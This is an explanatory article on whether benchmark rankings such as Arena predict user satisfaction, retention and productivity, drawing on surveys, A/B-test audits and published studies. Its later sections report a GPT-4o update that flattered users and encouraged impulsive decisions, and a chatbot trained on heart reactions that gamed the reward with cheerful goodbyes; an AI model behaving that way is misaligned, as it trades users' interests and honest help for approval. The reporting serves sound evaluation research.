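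Across all seven assistants, the rank correlation between satisfaction and Arena position is about 0.8. Nearly all of that correlation comes from Mistral and Llama, which did badly on both. Among the four assistants with the highest ratings, the correlation is zero. DeepSeek's users were as satisfied as ChatGPT's, although its best model ranked ten places lower. Gemini's users were less satisfied than either group, although its best model had the highest score.

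The result changes if people mostly used each company's everyday model rather than its best one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 2nd on Arena, GPT-5's chat version 10th, DeepSeek's best models 11th and Gemini 2.5 Flash 18th, which is the same order as the satisfaction ratings. Many Gemini users may well have used Flash, since 62% of them were on the free plan, but the survey did not ask which model people used. With only four products, it is easy to find a match or a mismatch by choosing which model represents each one.

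### Are the leading assistants equally satisfying?

Awan and colleagues do not firmly establish their conclusions that Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek satisfy their users about equally and that this shows a gap between benchmark rankings and user satisfaction.

The survey was too small to show that the assistants were equal. Claude led ChatGPT by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.35, even before allowing for people who rated both. The researchers would have needed about 1,600 raters per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no two of the seven assistants differed significantly, not even Claude and Llama.

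Near-equal satisfaction with Claude and ChatGPT is also roughly what Arena's scores would predict. A 5-point lead, like Claude's over GPT-4.5, means that voters prefer the leader 50.7% of the time. A difference that small would hardly show up on a five-point satisfaction scale.

Models with the same average score can also differ in ways that matter to users. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78, but 27.3% of ChatGPT's raters were extremely satisfied and about 19% were dissatisfied, compared with 17.5% and 5% of DeepSeek's. The 5% is only two people, so the difference may be partly due to chance. If the difference is real, users who mainly want to avoid a bad experience would be better off with DeepSeek, even though ChatGPT offers a better chance of an excellent one.

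The survey supports the leaderboards a little more on particular tasks. Claude's users rated it 4.00 for technical and analytical work, while Gemini's users rated it 3.19, a statistically significant difference. On Arena's leaderboard for building websites, Claude Opus 4.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 70 points, which corresponds to winning 60% of votes. The match is incomplete because OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first on that leaderboard, while ChatGPT's technical rating was only 3.65. However, the difference between Claude's and ChatGPT's ratings was not statistically significant.

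### The effect of the first assistant

Satisfaction with ChatGPT depended heavily on whether people had started with it. The 100 respondents whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while the 39 who had started with another assistant rated it 2.82. This gap of 1.34 points is larger than the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated assistants in the survey.

Awan and colleagues suggest that people's first assistant sets their expectations. Selection could also produce the gap. Some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had probably stopped using it, so they never rated it. People who started elsewhere may have tried ChatGPT briefly and stayed with the assistant they already preferred.

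Either way, the average depends on the mix of users. Of ChatGPT's raters, 71.9% had started with it, but only 28.9% of Claude's had started with Claude. If ChatGPT had Claude's share of first-time users and each group's ratings stayed the same, its average would be

0.289 × 4.16 + 0.711 × 2.82 = 3.21,

lower than every assistant except Llama. This does not show that Claude is really better, because the same adjustment might change Claude's average too, and the paper does not give the figures needed to make it. It does show that a difference of a few tenths of a point between two products can come entirely from who uses them.

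Paying users of ChatGPT were about as satisfied as free users, rating it 3.87 and 3.72 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Paying users often get stronger models, so a better model may add little to satisfaction. But people who pay also tend to expect more and use the assistant for harder work, which could hide a real benefit.

### Products and models

People in the survey rated products, which combine a model with an interface, a price, usage limits and a content policy. Arena's voters don't see those other features. When ChatGPT's users rated nine possible reasons for choosing it, the interface scored highest (4.06 out of 5) and the quality of its answers scored 3.55. DeepSeek's users rated word of mouth highest and gave its interface 3.00.

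The complaints were similarly mixed. Of 170 people who described their biggest frustration, 22.4% mentioned hallucination, such as invented citations, and 15.3% mentioned censorship, including refusals of acceptable requests. Another 10.0% said the assistant forgot earlier instructions, 8.8% complained about usage limits and 8.2% about slow replies.

Arena's conversations are short, so voters have little chance to discover that a model forgets instructions. The researchers sorted these complaints themselves and no second person checked their work, so the percentages are rough.

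The sample was also far from typical. Nearly 80% of respondents used AI assistants daily, 82% used at least two assistants, and 28% were software developers. They had also volunteered to answer a survey about AI. Casual users of a single assistant might care more about the interface and less about hallucination, or be easier to please.

Tests that keep the product the same and change only the model avoid several of these problems. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes such tests with a coding agent. Users were 5.86% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.83% more satisfied with it than with GPT-5. Adding a planning step to the agent made a difference of only 3.1%, so the choice of model mattered more.

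Arena's October ranking agrees with the comparison between the two Claude models but not with the one between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It placed GPT-5 at high effort 2nd for text and Claude Sonnet 4 39th. GPT-5 was also first for building websites, where Claude Sonnet 4 was not among the top ten. Editing existing code over many steps is a different task from answering a question or producing a single web page, and the agent may have run GPT-5 at a different effort setting. Still, a company choosing between these two models for a coding agent by Arena rank would have picked the one its users reported being less satisfied with.

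### Satisfaction with voice assistants

*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), a study of voice assistants, comes closest to a proper test. It measured 18 audio models on 40 benchmark tasks with about 16,000 questions, covering skills such as recognising speech, following instructions and using software tools. Gan, Held and Yang built the HUMANS benchmark from the results. It is unrelated to Prolific's HUMAINE.

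The researchers then randomly assigned each of 776 Americans to one of seven of the models for a single ten-minute conversation. A fifth of the conversations were free chat. In the rest, people had a goal, such as planning a week of healthy meals or booking a flight in a simulated system. Afterwards, they rated the assistant from 1 to 6, overall and on four qualities.

| Model | Benchmark score | Overall satisfaction |
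|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 0.575 | 4.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.589 | 4.66 |
| GPT-4o mini with separate speech software | 0.498 | 4.51 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 0.575 | 4.21 |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 0.507 | 3.98 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 0.466 | 3.69 |
| Ultravox 8B | 0.384 | 3.34 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.85, or 0.72 without Ultravox, the weakest model on both measures. The benchmark puts 17 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order as people's ratings, while guessing would get about half right on average. But it gives GPT-4o audio and Qwen3-Omni the same score, and people rated them 0.77 points apart, more than four times the standard error of that difference.

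People's comments help explain the gap. Of the 621 participants who mentioned a fault or suggested an improvement, 42.8% said the assistant sounded robotic, 18.8% said the conversation was stilted and 17.2% said the assistant talked too much, all of which the benchmark measures poorly. Only 4.7% complained of wrong or unreliable information, far fewer than in the text survey, perhaps because ten minutes gives people little time to discover an error.

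However, the most common complaints were not the ones that mattered most. Across individual conversations, overall satisfaction correlated at 0.78 with how well the assistant helped people reach their goal and at 0.63 with how natural it sounded. GPT-4o audio drew the most complaints about slow replies but still got the highest ratings. A developer who fixed the most common complaints first could put in a lot of effort for a small gain.

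### Can better weights predict satisfaction?

A benchmark usually counts every task equally, but users may care about some much more than others. Gan and colleagues therefore tried to learn the weights from the satisfaction ratings. If *x*_i is a model's score on question *i*, the predicted satisfaction is

*ŷ* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_n*x*_n,

and the fit chooses the weights that make

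Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + α Σ*w*_i²

as small as possible, where *y* is the satisfaction that people reported. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a fit with 100 questions and only six models could match the ratings exactly in endless ways, most of them useless for a new model.

This method reached a correlation of 0.98 with satisfaction using 100 selected questions. That figure is inflated because the researchers left out one model at a time and fitted the weights to the other six, but calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six used to fit the weights. They acknowledge this and give a fairer test in an appendix.

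In the fairer test, they fitted the weights to five models and predicted which of the remaining two people would rate higher. They did this for all 21 pairs:

| Questions used | Without learned weights | With learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 selected | 81% | 80% |
| 100 selected | 83% | 88% |
| 100 random | 83% | 76% |
| All 15,964 | 81% | 86% |

Learned weights improved the predictions by about one pair in 21 when the questions were well chosen, but made them worse when the questions were chosen at random. The 88% may be slightly high because the researchers selected the 100 questions using benchmark results from all 18 models, including the two left out.

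How much of this applies to text is uncertain. Text assistants have no voice that could sound robotic, and the weights would have to be learned again. All the participants were native English speakers in the US. The tasks mostly tested skills, so the study does not show how well human votes would have predicted the same ratings. The design would be easy to reuse for text, though. A researcher could randomly assign people to 20 or 30 text models, ask how satisfied they were, and compare their answers with Arena's existing scores.

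### Predicting one person's rating

A benchmark that predicts average satisfaction can still be a poor guide for an individual. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users, using only that person's votes. The average correlation between these individual rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking does not reflect most users' preferences.

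Some of the mismatch probably reflects taste, but one person's votes cover only a small part of the possible pairs, so even people with identical tastes would get different rankings. The large gap between the two correlations is another reason for caution in attributing the mismatch to taste, because people's tastes do not depend on which formula a researcher uses.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tried to predict how a particular user would rate a particular reply. They used 1,833 conversations in which 115 Chinese speakers planned meals, gifts, trips or a course of study with an assistant. The participants rated their satisfaction with 8,060 replies from 1 to 5, and gave 84% of them a 4 or a 5.

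In the researchers' evaluator, the language model Qwen3-8B first reads how the user rated replies on other kinds of task and writes a short "memory" of what separates that person's 3s from their 4s and their 4s from their 5s. It then uses this memory to grade the new replies. Finally, a program adjusts the grades to match how often the user gave each rating. If the user gave a 5 to 60% of past replies, the 60% of new replies with the best grades get a 5.

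The researchers tested it on 6,474 replies from 90 users:

| Method of prediction | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Best LLM judge without information about the user | 0.21 |
| Copying the user's rating of a similar earlier reply | 0.33 |
| LLM judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 |

Copying an old rating beat every judge that assessed the new reply without knowing the user. Much of the variation evidently comes from how generously people rate, which a judge can't learn from the reply. Even the best method accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings (0.36²). A stronger language model helped somewhat. With the same memory and adjustment, GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users, compared with 0.34 for Qwen3-8B.

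Predictions of dissatisfaction were also weak. The evaluator's F1 score, which combines the share of unhappy users it found with the share of its predictions of dissatisfaction that were correct, was 0.37 out of 1. Labelling every reply unsatisfactory would score about 0.27. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so the best possible score is unknown. Balepur and colleagues likewise found that LLM judges could not reliably predict researchers' satisfaction with reports written for them.

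Wang, Guo and colleagues also compared several evaluators' scores with users' own ratings of 584 conversations from User Reported Scenarios, and found correlations of 0.16 to 0.28. The 0.95 figure came from the same collection, after averaging. An evaluator can therefore correctly find that leisure requests go worse than factual ones and still predict poorly whether a given person liked a given answer.

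The researchers then used their evaluator to compare new models. Each model wrote replies at the same 300 points in the old conversations, and the evaluator predicted how the original user would have rated each reply. Kimi K2.6 came first with an average of 4.81, GPT-5.5 scored 4.69, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.64 and MiniMax M2.7 came last with 4.43.

As with other LLM judges, averaging makes this ranking more accurate than the individual predictions only if the evaluator's errors do not favour particular models. The adjustment step also assumes that people rate replies the same way they did when the conversations took place, but their standards may have risen since. The researchers did not show the new replies to the people whose ratings they were predicting, and they describe the benchmark as a way to screen models before a study with real users.

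## Do the scores predict what users do?

A score can predict some kinds of behaviour well if its makers build it for that purpose and check it against A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares how they behave. Meta has built such scores to predict return visits and heart reactions to an assistant's replies. But people can return or react without being satisfied. No sound study seems to have tested whether Arena's rankings predict how much people use a model or how long they stay with it.

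### What behaviour can show

Companies can record the behaviour of every user, whereas few people answer surveys. However, each measure can differ from satisfaction.

| Measure | Example | Why it can differ from satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | A thumbs-up or a heart on a reply | Few people react, and they may be responding to the tone |
| Return visits | A new conversation within six hours | The first answer may have failed |
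| Retention | Still using the assistant in the second week | An employer may require it, or switching may be a nuisance |
| Amount of use | Messages or tokens | A wordy model uses more tokens for the same job |
| Task results | Time taken, or whether code passes its tests | People can finish sooner and still dislike the assistant |

Suppose someone asks how to renew a passport. One assistant gives complete instructions, and the person doesn't need it again that day. Another doesn't mention the photograph, and the person comes back an hour later to ask about it. If a company rates assistants by return visits within six hours, the second assistant scores higher.

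### Will this change help users?

AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a correlation of 0.98 with Arena's. But a developer with a new version of one model needs to know how likely it is to do better with users if it scores, for example, 3 points higher on a test. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) argues that the developer cannot work this out from the test's agreement with human judgement. The developer needs a record of many similar changes that shows how each one affected both the test score and the results of an A/B test.

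In Schultzberg's simplest model, the effects of past changes follow bell curves. If *x* is the measured change in the test score and *y* is the true effect on users, then

predicted *y* = average *y* + *b*(*x* − average *x*),

where *b* is the covariance of the two true effects divided by the variance of *x*, including its measurement error. A noisier test has a smaller *b*, so its results move the prediction less.

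Schultzberg gives an invented example of a customer-support assistant. Changes to the assistant raise its test score by 0.5 points on average and the share of problems it solves by 0.05 percentage points. The true effects have a correlation of 0.77, and *b* is about 0.093. The formula then gives these predictions:

| Measured gain in test score | Predicted gain in problems solved | Chance that the change does not help |
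|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.10 percentage points | 33% |
| 3 points | 0.28 percentage points | 10% |
| 5 points | 0.47 percentage points | 2% |

A company willing to accept a 5% risk could skip the A/B test only after a gain of about 3.8 points on the benchmark, even though the benchmark is fairly good.

Noise can also make a good test look poor. In the same example, random error in the test scores and the A/B results would reduce the measured correlation from 0.77 to about 0.49. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known error variances before estimating the relationship.

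Such corrections do not remove an LLM judge's bias towards one version. Suppose the old version answers 70% of questions correctly and the new one 66%. The judge accepts every correct answer, along with 10% of the old version's wrong answers and 30% of the new version's, because the new one writes more confidently. It therefore accepts 73% of the old version's answers and 76% of the new version's, so the new version scores 3 points higher even though it is 4 points less accurate.

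Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 changes from an archive of A/B tests by the media site Upworthy. Although the measurements were precise, the test scores predicted the results only weakly, and the rule recommended an A/B test for every change. Upworthy was testing how to present articles, so this is little evidence about assistants, but it does show that a precise score can still be a poor predictor.

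A company that stops running A/B tests because it trusts its score no longer collects evidence on whether the score predicts what users do. Schultzberg therefore recommends A/B testing a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise release on the score alone.

### Meta's audit of an engagement score

In September 2026 Meta published a large check of this kind. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with the results of 27 A/B tests on one of the company's assistants. The tests contained 489 "contrasts", each comparing a new version with a control. Some new versions were different models, and others had different hidden instructions.

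The score works in four steps:

1. Both versions reply to the same 4,832 prompts, which come from real conversations.
2. A classifier, trained on records of past use, estimates the chance that the user would start a new session within six hours of each reply.
3. A program averages these estimates for each version and calculates the difference.
4. A formula combines the difference with three other facts known before the A/B test, and predicts the effect on engagement. One of these facts is whether the new version belongs to a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability. The others appear to include the length and formatting of its replies.

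The researchers describe three "alignments" that such a score needs. First, returning within six hours must be a good sign of the engagement that the A/B test measures over seven days. Second, the classifier must respond to real differences between versions, including behaviour not in its training records. Third, the prompts and the formula must preserve those differences when they turn thousands of estimates into one prediction. A better formula can't make up for a classifier that learned to predict the wrong thing. The audit tested all three alignments together, so it doesn't show that each one holds.

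The score makes a "call" only if its 95% interval lies entirely above or below zero. The call is correct if the A/B test's 95% interval lies entirely on the same side. F1 again combines the share of calls that are correct with the share of clear A/B results that the score caught:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + clear A/B results).

The main test used 113 contrasts from eight A/B tests that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula. The score predicted a direction for 75 contrasts, and 58 of those predictions were correct. In the other 17, the A/B test found no clear effect, so no prediction pointed the wrong way. The A/B tests found a clear effect in 68 contrasts overall, so F1 was 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%. The raw classifier, without the formula, made 72 predictions, of which 24 were correct and 31 pointed the wrong way, for an F1 of 34.3%.

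### Where the improvement came from

Nearly all of the formula's advantage came from comparisons between models of different tiers:

| Contrasts | Number | F1, raw classifier | F1, with formula | Wrong-direction calls, raw classifier | Wrong-direction calls, with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |

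The same weakness had appeared in an earlier batch of 90 contrasts. The classifier predicted that 22 versions from a different tier would raise engagement, but all 22 lowered it. The formula corrected all 22 predictions because it accounted for the tier.

Within a tier, the formula's gain of 3.7 points could be due to chance. This matters because Meta uses the score mainly to choose among stages of a model's training and among hidden instructions, and those versions usually share a tier. With an F1 of 66.7% and no wrong-direction calls, the formula is still useful for deciding which versions to test first, but the raw classifier did almost as well.

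The overall figure also depends heavily on a few experiments. One A/B test supplied 36 of the 113 contrasts, and F1 there was 51.6%. When Li and colleagues gave each of the eight A/B tests equal weight, the average was 63.0%, though three tests contained only one contrast each. The researchers made every prediction before users saw the new versions, but decided afterwards how to analyse the results, including the split by tier.

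They also tested whether longer conversations improve predictions, by ending some after the assistant's first reply and continuing others with a simulated user. On one set of contrasts, scoring 1,000 first replies gave an F1 of 68.2%, while scoring 250 conversations over three further turns gave 79.8% with the same number of classifier calls. But the researchers chose the best strategy using the same data, and in a wider comparison the benefit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the benefit is real, benchmarks made up mostly of single exchanges, including much of Arena, may miss some of what makes people return.

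### Did it beat human preference?

The audit does not show that an engagement classifier predicts behaviour better than human votes do. The researchers compared their score with five other evaluators in use at Meta, on 157 contrasts from seven A/B tests. They do not name these evaluators and describe them only as a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checkers.

| Evaluator | F1 |
|---|---|
| Engagement classifier with formula | 72.4% |
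| Raw engagement classifier | 55.0% |
| A | 46.7% |
| B | 45.8% |
| C | 43.9% |
| D | 16.7% |
| E | 0.0% |

A and B reported how often one version beat the other, so they may resemble pairwise benchmarks. The paper doesn't say whether any of the five used human votes or learned from human preferences. The figures for A and B are approximate because the researchers recovered them from screenshots.

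Even a score that predicted engagement perfectly would not necessarily predict satisfaction. Li and colleagues write that "engagement is not user welfare", and that their six-hour measure cannot distinguish people who return because the assistant helped from those who return because it didn't. They recommend using the score to decide which versions to test, but not which to release.

### Predicting heart reactions

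In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict a simpler action, whether a user adds a heart to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of replies receive a heart, which is called a Love reaction. The team trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. They then had ten past versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average estimates with the changes in heart reactions during A/B tests.

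The correlation across the ten versions was 0.95. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be a strong correlation.

Heart reactions are only weakly related to whether people stay. Users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That is equivalent to a 50% chance of staying rising to about 52%. Part of this link may exist because enthusiastic people give more hearts and stay longer, whatever the chatbot writes.

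The team next used the reward model's estimates in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. It gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and compared the three resulting versions in an A/B test:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
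| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase adds only 28 per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices. If its scores work like those of OpenAI's reward model, the fall from 1.53 to 1.28 means annotators would prefer the original version's answers about 56% of the time.

Replies from the versions trained for hearts were more cheerful and more likely to include a goodbye. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the largest weight produced endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and, in one conversation, repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions' replies contained about half as many follow-up questions as the original's.

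The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well after this training. For the version with the largest weight, its average estimate rose by 33%, while the real increase was 28%. But hearts had become a worse sign of a good reply, since the chatbot had learned to get them without being more helpful. The 0.95 correlation could not have shown this, because it came from versions not trained to attract hearts.

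Han and colleagues found the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also found that the reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. They recommend using it only with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Human judges were already known to reward some sycophancy, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update.

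OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results on fixed tests generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

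OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions, and launched the update because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the hidden instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

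Return visits, like the ratings, had favored the new version. In the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite four employees who said that A/B testers were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

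It is less certain that the A/B test was wrong about what most users would like. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not resemble the people in the test, and many others may have enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update because it encouraged behaviour that the company considered harmful, and neither ratings nor return visits were designed to detect that.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction in training.

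Return visits still mattered to OpenAI. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure, saying that people return when ChatGPT is useful. Usefulness is often the reason, but the April update shows that it cannot be the only one.

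### Engagement and wellbeing

In a joint study with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse wellbeing. This is a correlation, and loneliness could make people both feel worse and use a chatbot more. Either way, if a company counted every extra hour of use as a success, it would include hours spent by some of its unhappiest users.

Ratings of individual replies have a similar weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might weaken people's control over their own lives in ways they would regret. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this made up a relatively small share of use, but they received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The paper also notes that some people may want to leave decisions to an assistant, in which case the ratings would reflect a lasting preference,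 not just a momentary one.

### Programmers' preferences and their speed

Task results show what people achieved with an assistant, whatever they thought of it. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers, most of them students, work on short coding tasks for 35 minutes. Some had no AI help. The others used one of seven models, either in a chat window or as an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed.

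The researchers treated accepting a suggestion or copying code from the chat as a sign of preference. The table combines the chat and autocomplete versions of three models, except in columns that apply to only one version.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
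| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Without AI, programmers took about 400 seconds per task. CodeLlama 34B saved almost as much time as GPT-3.5, but programmers liked it least. Many complained that its autocomplete suggestions ignored the rest of their code. Its chat replies also took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other models'.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences do not correlate with productivity, but their evidence is limited. GPT-3.5 was both the most popular of the three models and the fastest to work with. Preference and productivity diverged only between the two CodeLlama models, and the differences between those two in acceptance and copying could be due to chance. Their difference in speed is better established. Programmers who used the 34B chat model finished tasks 22.8% faster than those who used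 the 7B one (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%).

GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only as a chat assistant, received the highest helpfulness rating, 6.9. Its users were not measurably faster than users of GPT-3.5's chat version, which was rated 6.3. No model significantly increased the number of tasks that people completed.

What programmers did after accepting a suggestion was more informative, because people often accept code just to see it properly laid out and then delete it. The researchers checked whether accepted code was unchanged after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5 remained unchanged more often than those from CodeLlama 7B, which matches the differences in time saved. An Arena vote is more like the first acceptance than the later check, because voters usually choose an answer before they have used it.

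These models are old, and real programming projects last much longer than 35 minutes. The method would still work with current models if researchers gave people enough time to find faults in code they had liked at first.

### Does Arena rank predict use?

Anyone can compare Arena's scores with public usage figures, but those figures are hard to interpret. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open-weight models, includes Arena ratings, Hugging Face download counts and traffic from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter warns that its rankings count tokens or requests, not users or spending. A model that writes twice as many tokens for the same job therefore appears twice as popular in a token count.

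Price and habit also affect use. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) followed three new models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025 and found that developers adopted them quickly and that demand settled within a few weeks. It raises the question of whether lasting demand reflects qualities that benchmarks do not measure. A weak link between rank and use might mean that the ranking misses such qualities, but it might equally mean that the highest-ranked model was too expensive.

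A strong link between scores and use would be ambiguous too, because a high rank can attract users by itself. If developers try a model because it is first on Arena, its use will rise even if the votes don't reflect how well it suits their work. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, who chose models mainly through their peers. They distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide, and preferred those based on human votes. Interviews with eight academics can't show how common these habits are among ordinary users or companies.

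A sound test would compare differences in Arena scores with the results of A/B tests, as Schultzberg recommends for other scores. Developers that test several unreleased versions both on Arena and on their own users may already have the data. For each pair of versions, they could check whether the one with the higher Arena score also kept more users or helped more of them finish their work.

They would need many pairs of versions. If two versions have 3,000 votes each, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about ±18 points, which is often larger than the difference. Unless the analysis corrects for that noise, Arena could look like a poor predictor just because the developer collected too few votes.
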